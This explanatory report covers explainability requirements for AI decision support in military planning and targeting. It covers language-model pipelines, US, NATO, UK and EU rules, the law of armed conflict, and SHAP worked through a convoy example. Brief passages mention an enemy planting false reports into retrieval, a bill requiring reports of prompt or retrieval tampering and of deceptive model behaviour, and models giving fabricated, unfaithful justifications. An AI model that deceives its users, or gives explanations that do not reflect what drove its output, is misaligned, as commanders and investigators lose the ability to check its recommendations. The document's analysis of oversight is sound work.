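# Explainability requirements for AI-assisted military decisions: SHAP, LIME and audit layers in language-model pipelines

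## How a language model comes to recommend a military action

Explainability is the degree to which people can get an account of why an AI system produced a particular output. It has become a practical concern for armed forces because software now advises commanders as well as sorting data for them. An AI decision-support system analyses information and recommends actions to a human, who decides. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks such systems could help with nearly any military process in which staff repeatedly interpret large volumes of mixed data and act on the result. It works through two examples, resupplying ammunition and planning daily air sorties. Many of the newest systems contain a large language model, a program that is trained on enormous amounts of text and answers in ordinary language. Lawmakers and commanders want to know why the model gives the answers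 it does.

### Tokens, prompts and chance

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software selects a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The starting text, called the prompt, usually contains standing instructions from the developer, the user's question and any documents the answer should draw on.

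Almost all current language models use a design called the Transformer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes its central operation, which recalculates each token's representation as a weighted sum over the tokens in the sequence, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves. The model repeats this through many layers, using billions of numbers fixed during training. Any word in the prompt can therefore influence any word in the answer. If the model recommends sending convoys south because a bridge is out, nobody can find a line in the program that produced that recommendation.

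Chance enters at the selection step. The model gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The setting *T* is the temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a higher one spreads it across more tokens. The software then usually picks each token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft Copilot which military documents it could usefully summarise. When they repeated the conversation on another day, they got extra suggestions for no apparent reason. Sampling could account for the difference, although the provider may also have changed something between the two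 days. Their version of Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, but newer models still sample their outputs. An explanation of a recommendation may therefore apply to only one of several the model could have given.

Training data also lacks current information, such as this morning's road conditions. Retrieval can supply it by finding stored documents and adding them to the model's input. In a common version, software converts the question and each stored document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then fetches the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's.

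Some systems let the model use other software. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* defines agents as AI entities that perform tasks on a user's behalf, such as running a scheduled search. The model writes a structured request, such as to look up a map or calculate a distance. Ordinary software carries out the request, and the result is added to the prompt for another round. Logistics probably needs this arrangement. Johansson and Riihonen judged that a language model for military logistics would have to work with other tools, since its strengths are analysing and producing text. With this arrangement, a final answer may depend on a dozen intermediate steps that the user never sees.

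### One request, from query to decision

Suppose a convoy has to carry medical supplies to a field hospital. A planning officer types into a decision-support system, "Should the convoy take the southern or the northern route tomorrow morning?" This question is called the query, and the series of steps it starts around the language model is called the pipeline.

The software first retrieves three reports. A drone image shows damage to the bridge on the northern route, and a driver reports the same damage. A weather forecast predicts rain, which would slow trucks on the unpaved southern road. The first two are reasons to take the southern route, and the forecast is a reason to take the northern one. The database might also hold an engineer's note that the bridge has reopened, which ranked too low for the software to retrieve. Analysing how the model used its input would not reveal this note,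 because the model never received it.

Some language models accept images directly, but in many pipelines a separate computer-vision program inspects the image and passes on a label. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public account of a working military pipeline. Maven, built by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main platform of this kind. Its vision models mark objects in live video with a yellow box, and in one demonstration language-model agents could query detections from an outside system. If the convoy system works the same way, the language model receives only the words "northern bridge: damaged" and has no way to check them against the image, so a mistaken label would be passed on as fact.

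Next the software joins its standing instructions, the three reports and the officer's query into one long text, the prompt. Whoever designed the prompt template chose which report comes first and how much of each to cut, and these choices can also shift the probabilities.

The model then writes, "Take the southern route, because the northern bridge is damaged." It generates both the recommendation and the reason token by token, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reason describes the computation that produced the recommendation.

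Depending on the display, the officer may see the full text with links to the reports or just a highlighted line on a map. The officer then accepts the route, rejects it or asks for more. CSIS notes that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user can select a detected target, compare the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike, all in one interface. This convenience also carries risks. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI recommendations also shorten the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

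Parts of a pipeline can also change while the screen looks much the same. Maven's language functions first ran on Anthropic's Claude model. After a dispute over terms of use, the Pentagon moved the work to other companies' models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that the switch in Maven had happened "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael also wants several models available at once. The same query and the same three reports might therefore pass through one model in spring and another in autumn, and the officer would learn little about the second model's answer from an explanation of the first's. An audit layer, which is software that records inputs, versions, outputs and human actions, can keep track of these changes.

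### Where such systems are in use in 2026

The convoy has a real counterpart in US Transportation Command, which moves troops, cargo and patients worldwide. After the war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, the command put data specialists on its operations floor, where they built about 33 apps in two weeks. One tool searched incoming State Department cables and summarised those that might affect the command's work, such as cables about restrictions on bases or overflight. Another summarised a day's aircraft and cargo movements, including late arrivals, in about 15 seconds, a task that used to take four or five people hours. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, gave these details in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). His account includes no figures on how often the summaries were right.

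Strike planning is the more contested use, and the public record establishes its outline but few details. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, confirmed in a video on March 11 that they were using advanced AI tools to sift data. He said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but did not name any system. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* added only that the military was "reportedly" using Maven and Claude. On March 12 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described Maven to a Palantir conference as one system that goes from identifying a target to a course of action to carrying it out, as Klare (2026) recounts in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Michael's later remarks confirmed that Claude had been part of Maven, but did not establish what it contributed to any particular strike.

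Much of the remaining evidence is second-hand. CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but it bases its description of Maven's language-model tools on unpublished Palantir documents, company demonstrations and a book of interviews with people involved. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists the separate tasks that AI tools can perform in targeting, including fusing intelligence, comparing courses of action and estimating collateral damage. According to the paper, it remains unclear how much human oversight those functions had in Iran.

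The same uncertainty surrounds the worst known incident of the war, the strike on a girls' school in Minab on the war's first day. Published death tolls range from 156 to nearly 200. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) relays media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Klare cites officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause, and RUSI also points to faulty historical data. If old data was the cause, the strike illustrates a limit of explanations. A perfect account of how a system used its inputs might show that a map record carried great weight without showing that the record was years out of date.

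A newer project, Agent Network, relies on agents. The Department of War announced it in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its tools are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options "within seconds". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, dates the announcement to June 25, 2026. The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own, and promises rigorous testing. It published no performance results, so the speed is still a goal. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

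Military use of these systems has grown beyond small trials. CSIS estimates that Maven had roughly 80,000 users by 2026, extrapolating from a reported 20,000 in May 2025, and in October the Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

### What counts as an explanation

People who ask for an explanation of the convoy recommendation may want different things. Researchers often want to understand the model in general. Atakishiyev and colleagues call this mechanistic interpretability when it concerns a language model's inner workings. It might show, for example, which internal components respond to place names. The planning officer has little immediate use for that and wants to know which of the three reports, if any, tipped this recommendation towards the south. Atakishiyev and colleagues call explaining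 a single output in this way local explainability.

A justification, by contrast, gives the reasons why the southern route is the right choice, for example that the trucks are too heavy for a damaged bridge and the hospital can wait an extra hour. The officer could give these reasons without knowing anything about the model, and they could be sound even if the model had arrived at "south" by accident. An investigator looking into a lost convoy would need the justification to judge the officer and the explanation of the output to judge the software. Demands for explainable military AI, including legal ones, can refer to either, and a method that provides the explanation does not necessarily provide the justification.

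Most techniques explain single outputs, and many do so post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation afterwards without changing the model. SHAP, for instance, divides credit for a recommendation among its inputs, while LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case. A language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, but Atakishiyev and colleagues caution that it remains unclear whether such reasoning is faithful to what the model did.

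Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing a person finds it. An explanation can have one without the other, as the convoy example shows.

Suppose the system explains that it chose the southern route because the northern bridge is damaged, which any officer would find plausible. An engineer then removes both bridge reports from the prompt and runs the model repeatedly. It still recommends the south, although the only remaining report is a forecast that favours the north. The officer's query mentioned the southern route first, and when the engineer reverses the order, the model recommends the north, with or without the bridge reports. The explanation was unfaithful because the damaged bridge, though a good reason to go south, did not determine the model's answer.

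The faithful explanation in this case would be that the model favoured whichever route the query named first. This explanation is worth having because the next recommendation could be just as arbitrary, and the route named first could then be the dangerous one. But it sounds absurd, and a busy officer might well dismiss it as a glitch in the explanation software.

The engineer had to remove both bridge reports to test whether the model relied on the bridge. If only the drone image had been removed, the driver's report would still have supplied the same fact, and the recommendation could have stayed the same even if the model relied entirely on the bridge. Duplicate evidence is common in intelligence work, and any method that scores reports one at a time can miss how much a model relies on the fact they share.

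Language models write so well that they widen the gap between an explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness, compared with older software. In a separate report on decision-support systems, CSET warns that language models can mislead users by presenting incorrect information confidently and fabricating justifications, and that they can make people more willing to accept a mistaken recommendation. An officer can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but somebody has to change the inputs and run the model again to see whether the explanation is faithful.

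## What laws and military policies ask for

Few of the rules on military AI mention faithfulness or plausibility. They call for systems that are traceable, auditable, understandable or transparent, and usually leave others to decide what meets those standards. Their legal force varies. An act of Congress binds the Pentagon, a directive also binds it but can be changed by the secretary of defense, and NATO's principles are a political commitment between governments. The most specific provisions concern weapons and targeting, so software that chooses a route for a medical convoy often falls outside them.

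### The Pentagon's own rules

In February 2020 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "traceable", requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. It also requires methods, data sources and documentation to be transparent and open to audit. The principle applies to all the department's AI, in combat and outside it, so it covers the convoy tool. But it concerns the system in general, so a planning officer who knows that the tool retrieves reports and passes them to a language model could satisfy it without knowing why the tool recommended the southern route this morning.

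The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last updated in January 2023, is more demanding. This internal order binds the whole department, including the armed services. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the interface must be readily understandable to trained operators. Weapons that contain AI must comply with the 2020 principles. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, but it sets no test for whether those personnel have explained anything. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

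The directive is about weapons, however, and most decision-support systems are not weapons. Its category of semi-autonomous weapons does include functions such as cuing and prioritising targets. A planning platform that recommends a target to an officer, who then orders a strike with an ordinary missile, is harder to classify. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The directive does not apply to the convoy tool, which selects a road and has no part in any attack.

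The AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026, puts more weight on speed. It aims to give the military new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it tells the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, read that as a sign that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Neither demand rules out explanations, but 30 days is a short time to check whether a new model's explanations match what it does, particularly if testers have to repeat the work for each release.

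The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, then gave the secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 itself and required annual reviews after that. It also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its attached guidance, and ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days. The deadline for both was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, which leaves the 2023 version as the latest public one. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but those notices need not be public.

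The memorandum suggests what a new directive might contain. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Controllability, for example, means that people can watch how a system runs and what results from it, and can step in to correct problems. An officer could do that with the convoy tool by checking whether the trucks arrive and switching the tool off if they keep getting stuck. None of the four definitions requires anyone to know why the tool recommended a route, and the memorandum does not mention explainability.

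The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. This may help with explanations indirectly, because a military user whose system gave different answers on different days, as Copilot did for Johansson and Riihonen, could check whether the provider had changed it. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for meeting its civil-liberties obligations but does not specify what information about a system's outputs they should receive to do so.

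Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that June about the coming rewrite. He asked, among other things, how the department would balance rapid adoption against the risk of adversaries manipulating AI systems to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. In the convoy example, an enemy could attempt this by planting a false report about the bridge. If an explanation picked out that report, the officer would at least know what to check.

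The department has also had few people to carry out its existing policies. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a report published on October 14 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. As of February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete, and its working council on responsible AI had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI, had got in the way. The GAO recommended that the department address the staffing needs and give the council a formal charter. These figures cover responsible AI as a whole and do not measure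 how many fielded systems lack adequate explanations, but they suggest that a new rule on explanations would fall to an office already short of staff.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress responded with several bills in the summer of 2026. The three most relevant were two drafts of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises military spending, and a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand. All three deal with what people should be able to find out about a military AI system, but they differ in which systems they cover and how much they let the Pentagon decide.

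The House text, Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, is the loosest. A subcommittee draft from May would give the secretary a year to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies, and would extend them beyond weapons to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force. The draft lists operational planning, target development and engagement recommendations as examples, so it would settle the uncertainty over platforms such as Maven. The convoy tool would probably not be covered unless the convoy were part of an attack plan.

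The new policies would have to include "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability" for all these systems. The section does not define these terms. In ordinary use, auditability means that an outsider can check the system, traceability means that someone can later reconstruct how a result came about, and accountability means that an identifiable person answers for the decision. The Pentagon could meet all three requirements with good records and a clear chain of command, without showing commanders what a recommendation is based on when they make a decision.

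Leaving this much open can be defended, because a targeting system and a fuel-planning system need different checks, and a definition written in 2026 might fit the models of 2028 badly. The House draft would also let Congress see how the Pentagon settles the details. The secretary would have to report on progress after 180 days, brief the defence committees once the policies were finished, and then report twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems had been approved, restricted or suspended. But the draft also shares the January strategy's goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. It would balance that with a registry of each system's version history, performance and security status, which an investigator could use to find out which model was running on a given day.

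The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft is more specific. According to Liang, it would require systems to let human operators supervise and intervene, to give those operators adequate monitoring data, and to "maintain records of target selection data and logic". It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Much of this comes from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its base text.

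The word "logic" is difficult to apply to a language model, which has no list of rules like the ones engineers could store for older targeting software, such as "flag any vehicle that stops within 200 metres of the depot". A contractor might store the prompt and the model version, the reasoning the model wrote out before its answer, or scores for how much each report contributed, and call any of these the logic. Storing the prompt and model version would let someone run the case again. The written reasoning might not reflect how the model reached its answer, and the record would then preserve a mistaken account of the decision. The committee's phrase also concerns the selection of targets, which the convoy tool does not do.

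The draft is no clearer on what humans must do with the information. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the draft would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment, but does not describe that judgment. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions, but Liang notes that the department's latest budget request cuts the office's funding by two-thirds.

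Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, comes closest to requiring an explanation for the person who decides. It would create a class of "high-consequence" applications, including AI that supports lethal targeting. An official at or above the level of under secretary or vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve each one in writing before deployment. Section 3 would make approval depend on logging, auditability and record retention good enough for oversight, investigation and after-action review. The bill would also require documentation of each application's intended missions, known limitations, failure modes and assumptions, which an adviser or tester could read before anyone used the system.

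Section 4 of the bill requires each application to have an accountable human decision-maker, or a chain of them. They must have access, "to the extent technically feasible", to the information needed to understand the basis for significant outputs or recommendations. They must also have the authority and practical ability to pause or override the system. The bill therefore separates records for later review from information for the person who has to act, while the House draft combines the two.

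How much this would achieve depends on the last five words. A vendor could argue that no one can yet give a complete and faithful account of why a model with billions of parameters produced a given sentence. If that is what "the basis" means, the clause might require nothing. A narrower reading would give the clause some force, because it is clearly feasible to list the three reports that the convoy software retrieved, show their dates and record that the model never received the engineer's note about the reopened bridge. The bill does not specify which reading applies or who decides what is feasible. Both lists of requirements also apply only "as appropriate to the application", which gives the Pentagon further discretion.

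This is also the only one of the three texts that might cover the convoy tool. Its definition of high-consequence applications includes "mission-critical logistics and sustainment", but logistics is not among the categories the secretary must designate. The secretary could still add the tool if its malfunction would pose a material risk of death or major mission failure. Software that routes supplies to a field hospital might well qualify.

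The bill covers an unusually wide range of pipeline problems. Contractors that supply the most capable models would have to report tampering with stored documents used for retrieval, or with the standing instructions in a prompt, within 72 hours of discovery. An explanation alone would not reveal such tampering. Contractors would have seven days to report some other problems, such as deceptive behaviour by a model that the Pentagon did not know about.

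None of the three had become law by December 8, 2026, but the two defence drafts had got much further than Gillibrand's bill. The House committee approved its version on June 5, with the instruction to update the directive intact, and the full House passed the act on July 22. The Senate committee finished its text on June 10 and reported it on June 16. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on those two versions, which appears on the House side as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. Negotiators often rewrite or drop provisions, so the May and June wording shows what each committee wanted but may differ from what the Pentagon must follow.

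Gillibrand introduced her bill on June 2, and there is no sign that it has advanced since. Liang found that the Senate committee relied mainly on the Coons-Reed bill and on parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. In October, a bipartisan group of senators proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

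### NATO, Britain and the European Union

NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists "explainability and traceability" among its six principles of responsible use. The principle calls for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, and for allies to use review methods and procedures to achieve this, including checks at NATO or national level. It applies equally to logistics and targeting. It does not specify who must understand an application or how well, and an ally that ignored it would face political embarrassment at most. It probably has most of its practical effect through national rules and NATO's own procurement requirements.

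Britain has gone further in turning principles into internal rules. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, which puts its 2022 ethical principles into practice. One of these, "understanding", requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers to make the means of understanding an explicit part of the system. Because it includes outputs, this principle covers the convoy tool's recommendation to go south, whereas general knowledge of how the tool works could satisfy the American "traceable" principle. JSP 936 applies across British defence, whether or not a weapon is involved, and makes named senior people responsible for carrying it out. It is still departmental policy, and the word "appropriately" leaves each project to decide how much understanding is enough.

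The European Union has the most detailed general law on AI, but Article 2 of its AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on use, so a supplier that sells the same software to a civilian agency must comply with the act for that sale. The act classes a system that prioritises civilian ambulance dispatch as high-risk, so its provider must build it to keep logs and make it transparent enough for its deployers to interpret its output. The act places no such duty on the provider of a military system that does similar work for a field hospital. The drafters justified the exclusion partly by arguing that defence is mainly a matter for member states and partly by arguing that public international law is the more suitable framework for military AI.

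### The law of armed conflict

International law does not require military AI systems to be explainable, but it places duties on people, some of which are hard to carry out without information about what a system is doing. The main text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

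The duty to verify targets applies only to attacks, so it does not cover the convoy. But the same article also requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including troop and supply movements. If the southern road ran through a crowded refugee camp, the officer would have to take that into account even if the software had used only data on bridges and rain.

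Before an attack, a commander has a duty to verify the target, and an explanation of the software's recommendation is one way to meet it. A lawyer could argue that the duty requires an explanation, because a commander who does not know which evidence lies behind a recommendation can hardly check that evidence, and repeating what the software said is not verification. But a commander can also verify a target without understanding the software, for example by having a drone crew look at the building again. Armed forces have also relied for decades on radars and other sensors that few of their users could explain, because tests had established how often they were wrong. The value of an explanation depends on whether it directs the commander to facts that still need checking. A list of the underlying reports with their dates might do this better than a detailed account of the model's internal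 workings.

Article 36 of the protocol applies earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States disagree on whether this rule covers software that only gives advice. A reviewer examining such software needs to know how it behaves across many situations, so an explanation of one recommendation is of limited use. Frequent updates also complicate the review. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, advises states to review a weapon again if a modification changes its function. It is unclear whether replacing one language model with another, as happened in Maven, should count as such a change.

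The ICRC, whose recommendations do not bind governments, also comes closer than most states to treating explainability as a legal requirement, at least for weapons. In 2021 it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". That standard concerns what a weapon does to people and objects, so a weapon with predictable effects could meet it even if nobody could interpret its software. A weapon that gave fluent reasons but then behaved erratically could fail it. For decision-support systems, the ICRC holds that humans must make the legal judgments and that software should only support those judgments.

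### When a chart of scores is enough

Most of these texts leave the specific requirement to the contract. Suppose a contract for the convoy software includes the clause "The system shall provide an explanation for each recommendation." The vendor adds a feature-attribution chart, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For the southern route, it shows the drone image at +0.30, the driver's report at +0.25 and the weather forecast at −0.10. The chart looks sensible because the two bridge reports favour the south and the rain counts against it. A contracting officer would struggle to argue that the vendor had not provided an explanation.

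Yet the chart could accompany the faulty system described earlier, which recommended whichever route the query named first. If the vendor scored only the three reports, the chart has no bar for the order of the routes. It also doesn't show that the model never received the engineer's note, or whether the scores would be similar if the model ran again. The officer would be misled about what determined the recommendation even if every score were correct for the question the vendor chose to ask.

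A tighter contract would name a person, a question and a test. It might require that when the system presents a fact as decisive, removing every report of that fact changes the recommendation in at least 90 of 100 trial cases. It might also require that swapping the order of the routes in the query leaves the recommendation unchanged in at least 95. The parties would negotiate the exact thresholds, but a vendor could fail these tests, and the faulty convoy system would. Drafters can reasonably object to naming a method such as SHAP, because methods go out of date. This is less of a problem for tests like these, which apply to whatever method the vendor uses. The main drawback is that somebody has to rerun the trials whenever the model, the prompt or the retrieval software changes, which would be a lot of work for an office with three people.

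The contract would also need to say who the explanation is for. The American proposals mostly serve investigators, through logs, records and version histories, and Gillibrand's section 4 is the main attempt to help commanders. A single chart is unlikely to serve everyone, because people ask about the same recommendation at different times and for different reasons.

| Who asks | What they have to decide | What they need to know | When |
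|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Whether to send the convoy south | Which reports support each route, how old they are, whether they come from separate sources, and how reliable the system has been in similar cases | Before the convoy leaves, perhaps with only minutes to spare |
| Legal adviser | Whether the armed forces may lawfully use the system, and whether a planned operation is lawful | The system's intended uses, limits and known failures; for an attack, the evidence about the target and the expected civilian harm | Before the system enters service, and again before an attack |
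| Tester | Whether the system is fit for use | Whether irrelevant changes, such as the order of the routes, alter its recommendations, and whether its explanations predict what it does when the inputs change | Before fielding, and after each change to the model, prompt or data sources |
| Investigator | What went wrong and who should answer for it | The exact prompt, the documents the software retrieved and missed, the model version, the output, and what the officer saw and did | After the event, possibly months later |

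## SHAP: dividing a recommendation among its inputs

Making a chart of scores for the convoy recommendation requires a rule for dividing the credit among the reports. SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where it was used to decide how much money each person should receive when several people produce a gain together.

### Sharing a joint gain

In *A value for n-person games* (1953), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out what taking part in a game is worth to each player, assuming that the players cooperate and can pass money freely among themselves. He later illustrated the idea with a market for gloves in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967). In a small version, one trader owns a left glove and two others own a right glove each. A pair sells for $1, and an odd glove is worthless.

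Under Shapley's rule, the traders enter a room one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds to the value of the gloves in the room. The owner of the left glove adds $1 unless they arrive first, which happens in two of the six possible orders, so they receive 67 cents on average. The owner of a right glove adds $1 only when the left glove is already there and the other right glove is not. This happens in one of the six orders, so each right-glove owner receives 17 cents on average. In a competitive market the right gloves would sell for nothing, because one is always spare. Shapley's rule gives their owners something because either could have completed the pair.

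The general formula is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all players, *n* is their number, and $\phi_i$ is player *i*'s share, known as the Shapley value. The sum runs over every group *S* of players who might have arrived before *i*, including the empty group. The function *v* gives what a group can earn on its own, so the term in square brackets is *i*'s marginal contribution, the amount *i* adds by joining *S*. The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1). The fraction is the proportion of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

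Shapley derived this rule from a few conditions, or axioms, which textbooks now usually count as four, and it is the only rule that satisfies them all. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole gain. Symmetry gives equal shares to two players who add the same amount to every group, and the dummy axiom gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. Additivity requires a player's share in two games combined to equal the sum of that player's shares in each.

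### From players to inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. The inputs of a model take the place of the players, and the change in the model's output takes the place of the money. Others had already used Shapley's idea to explain individual predictions. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, LIME among them, all describe an output with the same kind of sum:

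$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i$$

Each $z_i$ is 1 if input *i* is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_0$ is the output when every input is absent. They argued that only Shapley values give such a sum three desirable properties: the scores add up to the actual output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs.

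*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) identifies a gap in this argument. A rule that always adds the inputs in one fixed order also has all three properties, yet it can give the last input all the credit for a result that needed every input equally. Requiring symmetry as well rules this out. Without it, a vendor could favour the drone image in such cases by always adding it last.

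Lundberg and Lee also checked whether people share credit in the same way. In one test, 52 people read about three men who earned $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly. The second man answered four and the third none. Shapley's rule gives them $3, $2 and nothing. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods tested, which suggests that the rule seems fair to people. But the participants knew exactly how the men had earned the prize, so the result doesn't show whether SHAP scores help anyone understand a model whose workings they don't know.

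### The convoy, order by order

Suppose the officer asks about the convoy again a week later. Engineers have reopened the northern bridge. A drone image (R) shows a landslide on the southern road, a driver's report (D) describes the same landslide, and a weather forecast (W) again predicts rain. All three now favour the northern route. A tester runs the model many times with each combination of reports in the prompt and counts how often it recommends north.

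| Reports in the prompt | Probability of recommending north |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| R | 0.80 |
| D | 0.80 |
| W | 0.50 |
| R and D | 0.80 |
| R and W | 0.90 |
| D and W | 0.90 |
| R, D and W | 0.90 |

Whichever landslide report is added first raises the probability by 0.40, and the second adds nothing because it repeats the same news. The forecast adds 0.10 whatever else is in the prompt. SHAP divides the total rise of 0.50, from 0.40 to 0.90, among the three reports. To do this, the tester adds the reports in each of the six possible orders and notes how much the probability rises at each step.

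| Order | R adds | D adds | W adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, D, W | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| R, W, D | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| D, R, W | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| D, W, R | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| W, R, D | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| W, D, R | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.20** | **0.20** | **0.10** |

The drone image adds 0.40 in the three orders where it comes before the driver's report and nothing in the other three, so its average is 0.20. The driver's report likewise adds 0.40 only when it comes before the drone image, so its average is also 0.20. The three averages add up to 0.50, as efficiency requires.

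The formula gives the same result without the need to list the orders. Four groups of inputs can come before the drone image: no inputs (weight 1/3), the driver's report alone (1/6), the forecast alone (1/6), or both (1/3). The image adds 0.40 to the groups without the driver's report and nothing to the others, so its share is 0.40/3 + 0.40/6 = 0.20.

This example also shows why the axioms allow only one answer. Measured from the starting 0.40, the table is the sum of four pieces: +0.40 whenever R is present, +0.40 whenever D is present, +0.10 whenever W is present, and −0.40 whenever R and D are both present, which cancels the double counting. A piece that depends on a single report belongs entirely to that report. Symmetry splits the −0.40 equally between R and D. By additivity, R's score is the sum of its shares, 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey,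 2026) outlines the general proof, which breaks any such table into pieces of this kind.

### Removing one report at a time

A method that needs less computation starts from the full prompt and removes one report at a time. As with the two bridge reports earlier, either landslide report is enough without the other, so removing just one leaves the probability at 0.90 and both score 0. Removing the forecast lowers the probability to 0.80, so it scores 0.10. An officer who saw a chart of these scores would conclude that the model had recommended north because of the rain, although news of the landslide accounted for 0.40 of the 0.50 rise.

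The method can also give too much credit. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives the example of an output that changes only when two inputs are both present. Removing either one undoes the whole change, so each gets full credit and the scores add up to twice the actual effect.

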